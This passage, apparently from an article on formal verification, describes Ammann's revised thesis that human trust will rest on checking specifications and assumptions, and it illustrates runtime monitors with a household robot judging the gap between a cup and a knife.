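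According to the revised thesis, people will have to examine the specifications and the assumptions around them, because trust will depend on these as machines take over more of the proving. Ammann wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and she also plans for monitors that check during operation whether new observations fit the model. For a household robot, one assumption to examine would be that a particular combination of latents represents the gap between the cup and the knife. A monitor could compare the forecast gap with the gap computed from the encoder's output a moment later, but if the encoder misreads both scenes in the same way, only an independent measurement will reveal the error.
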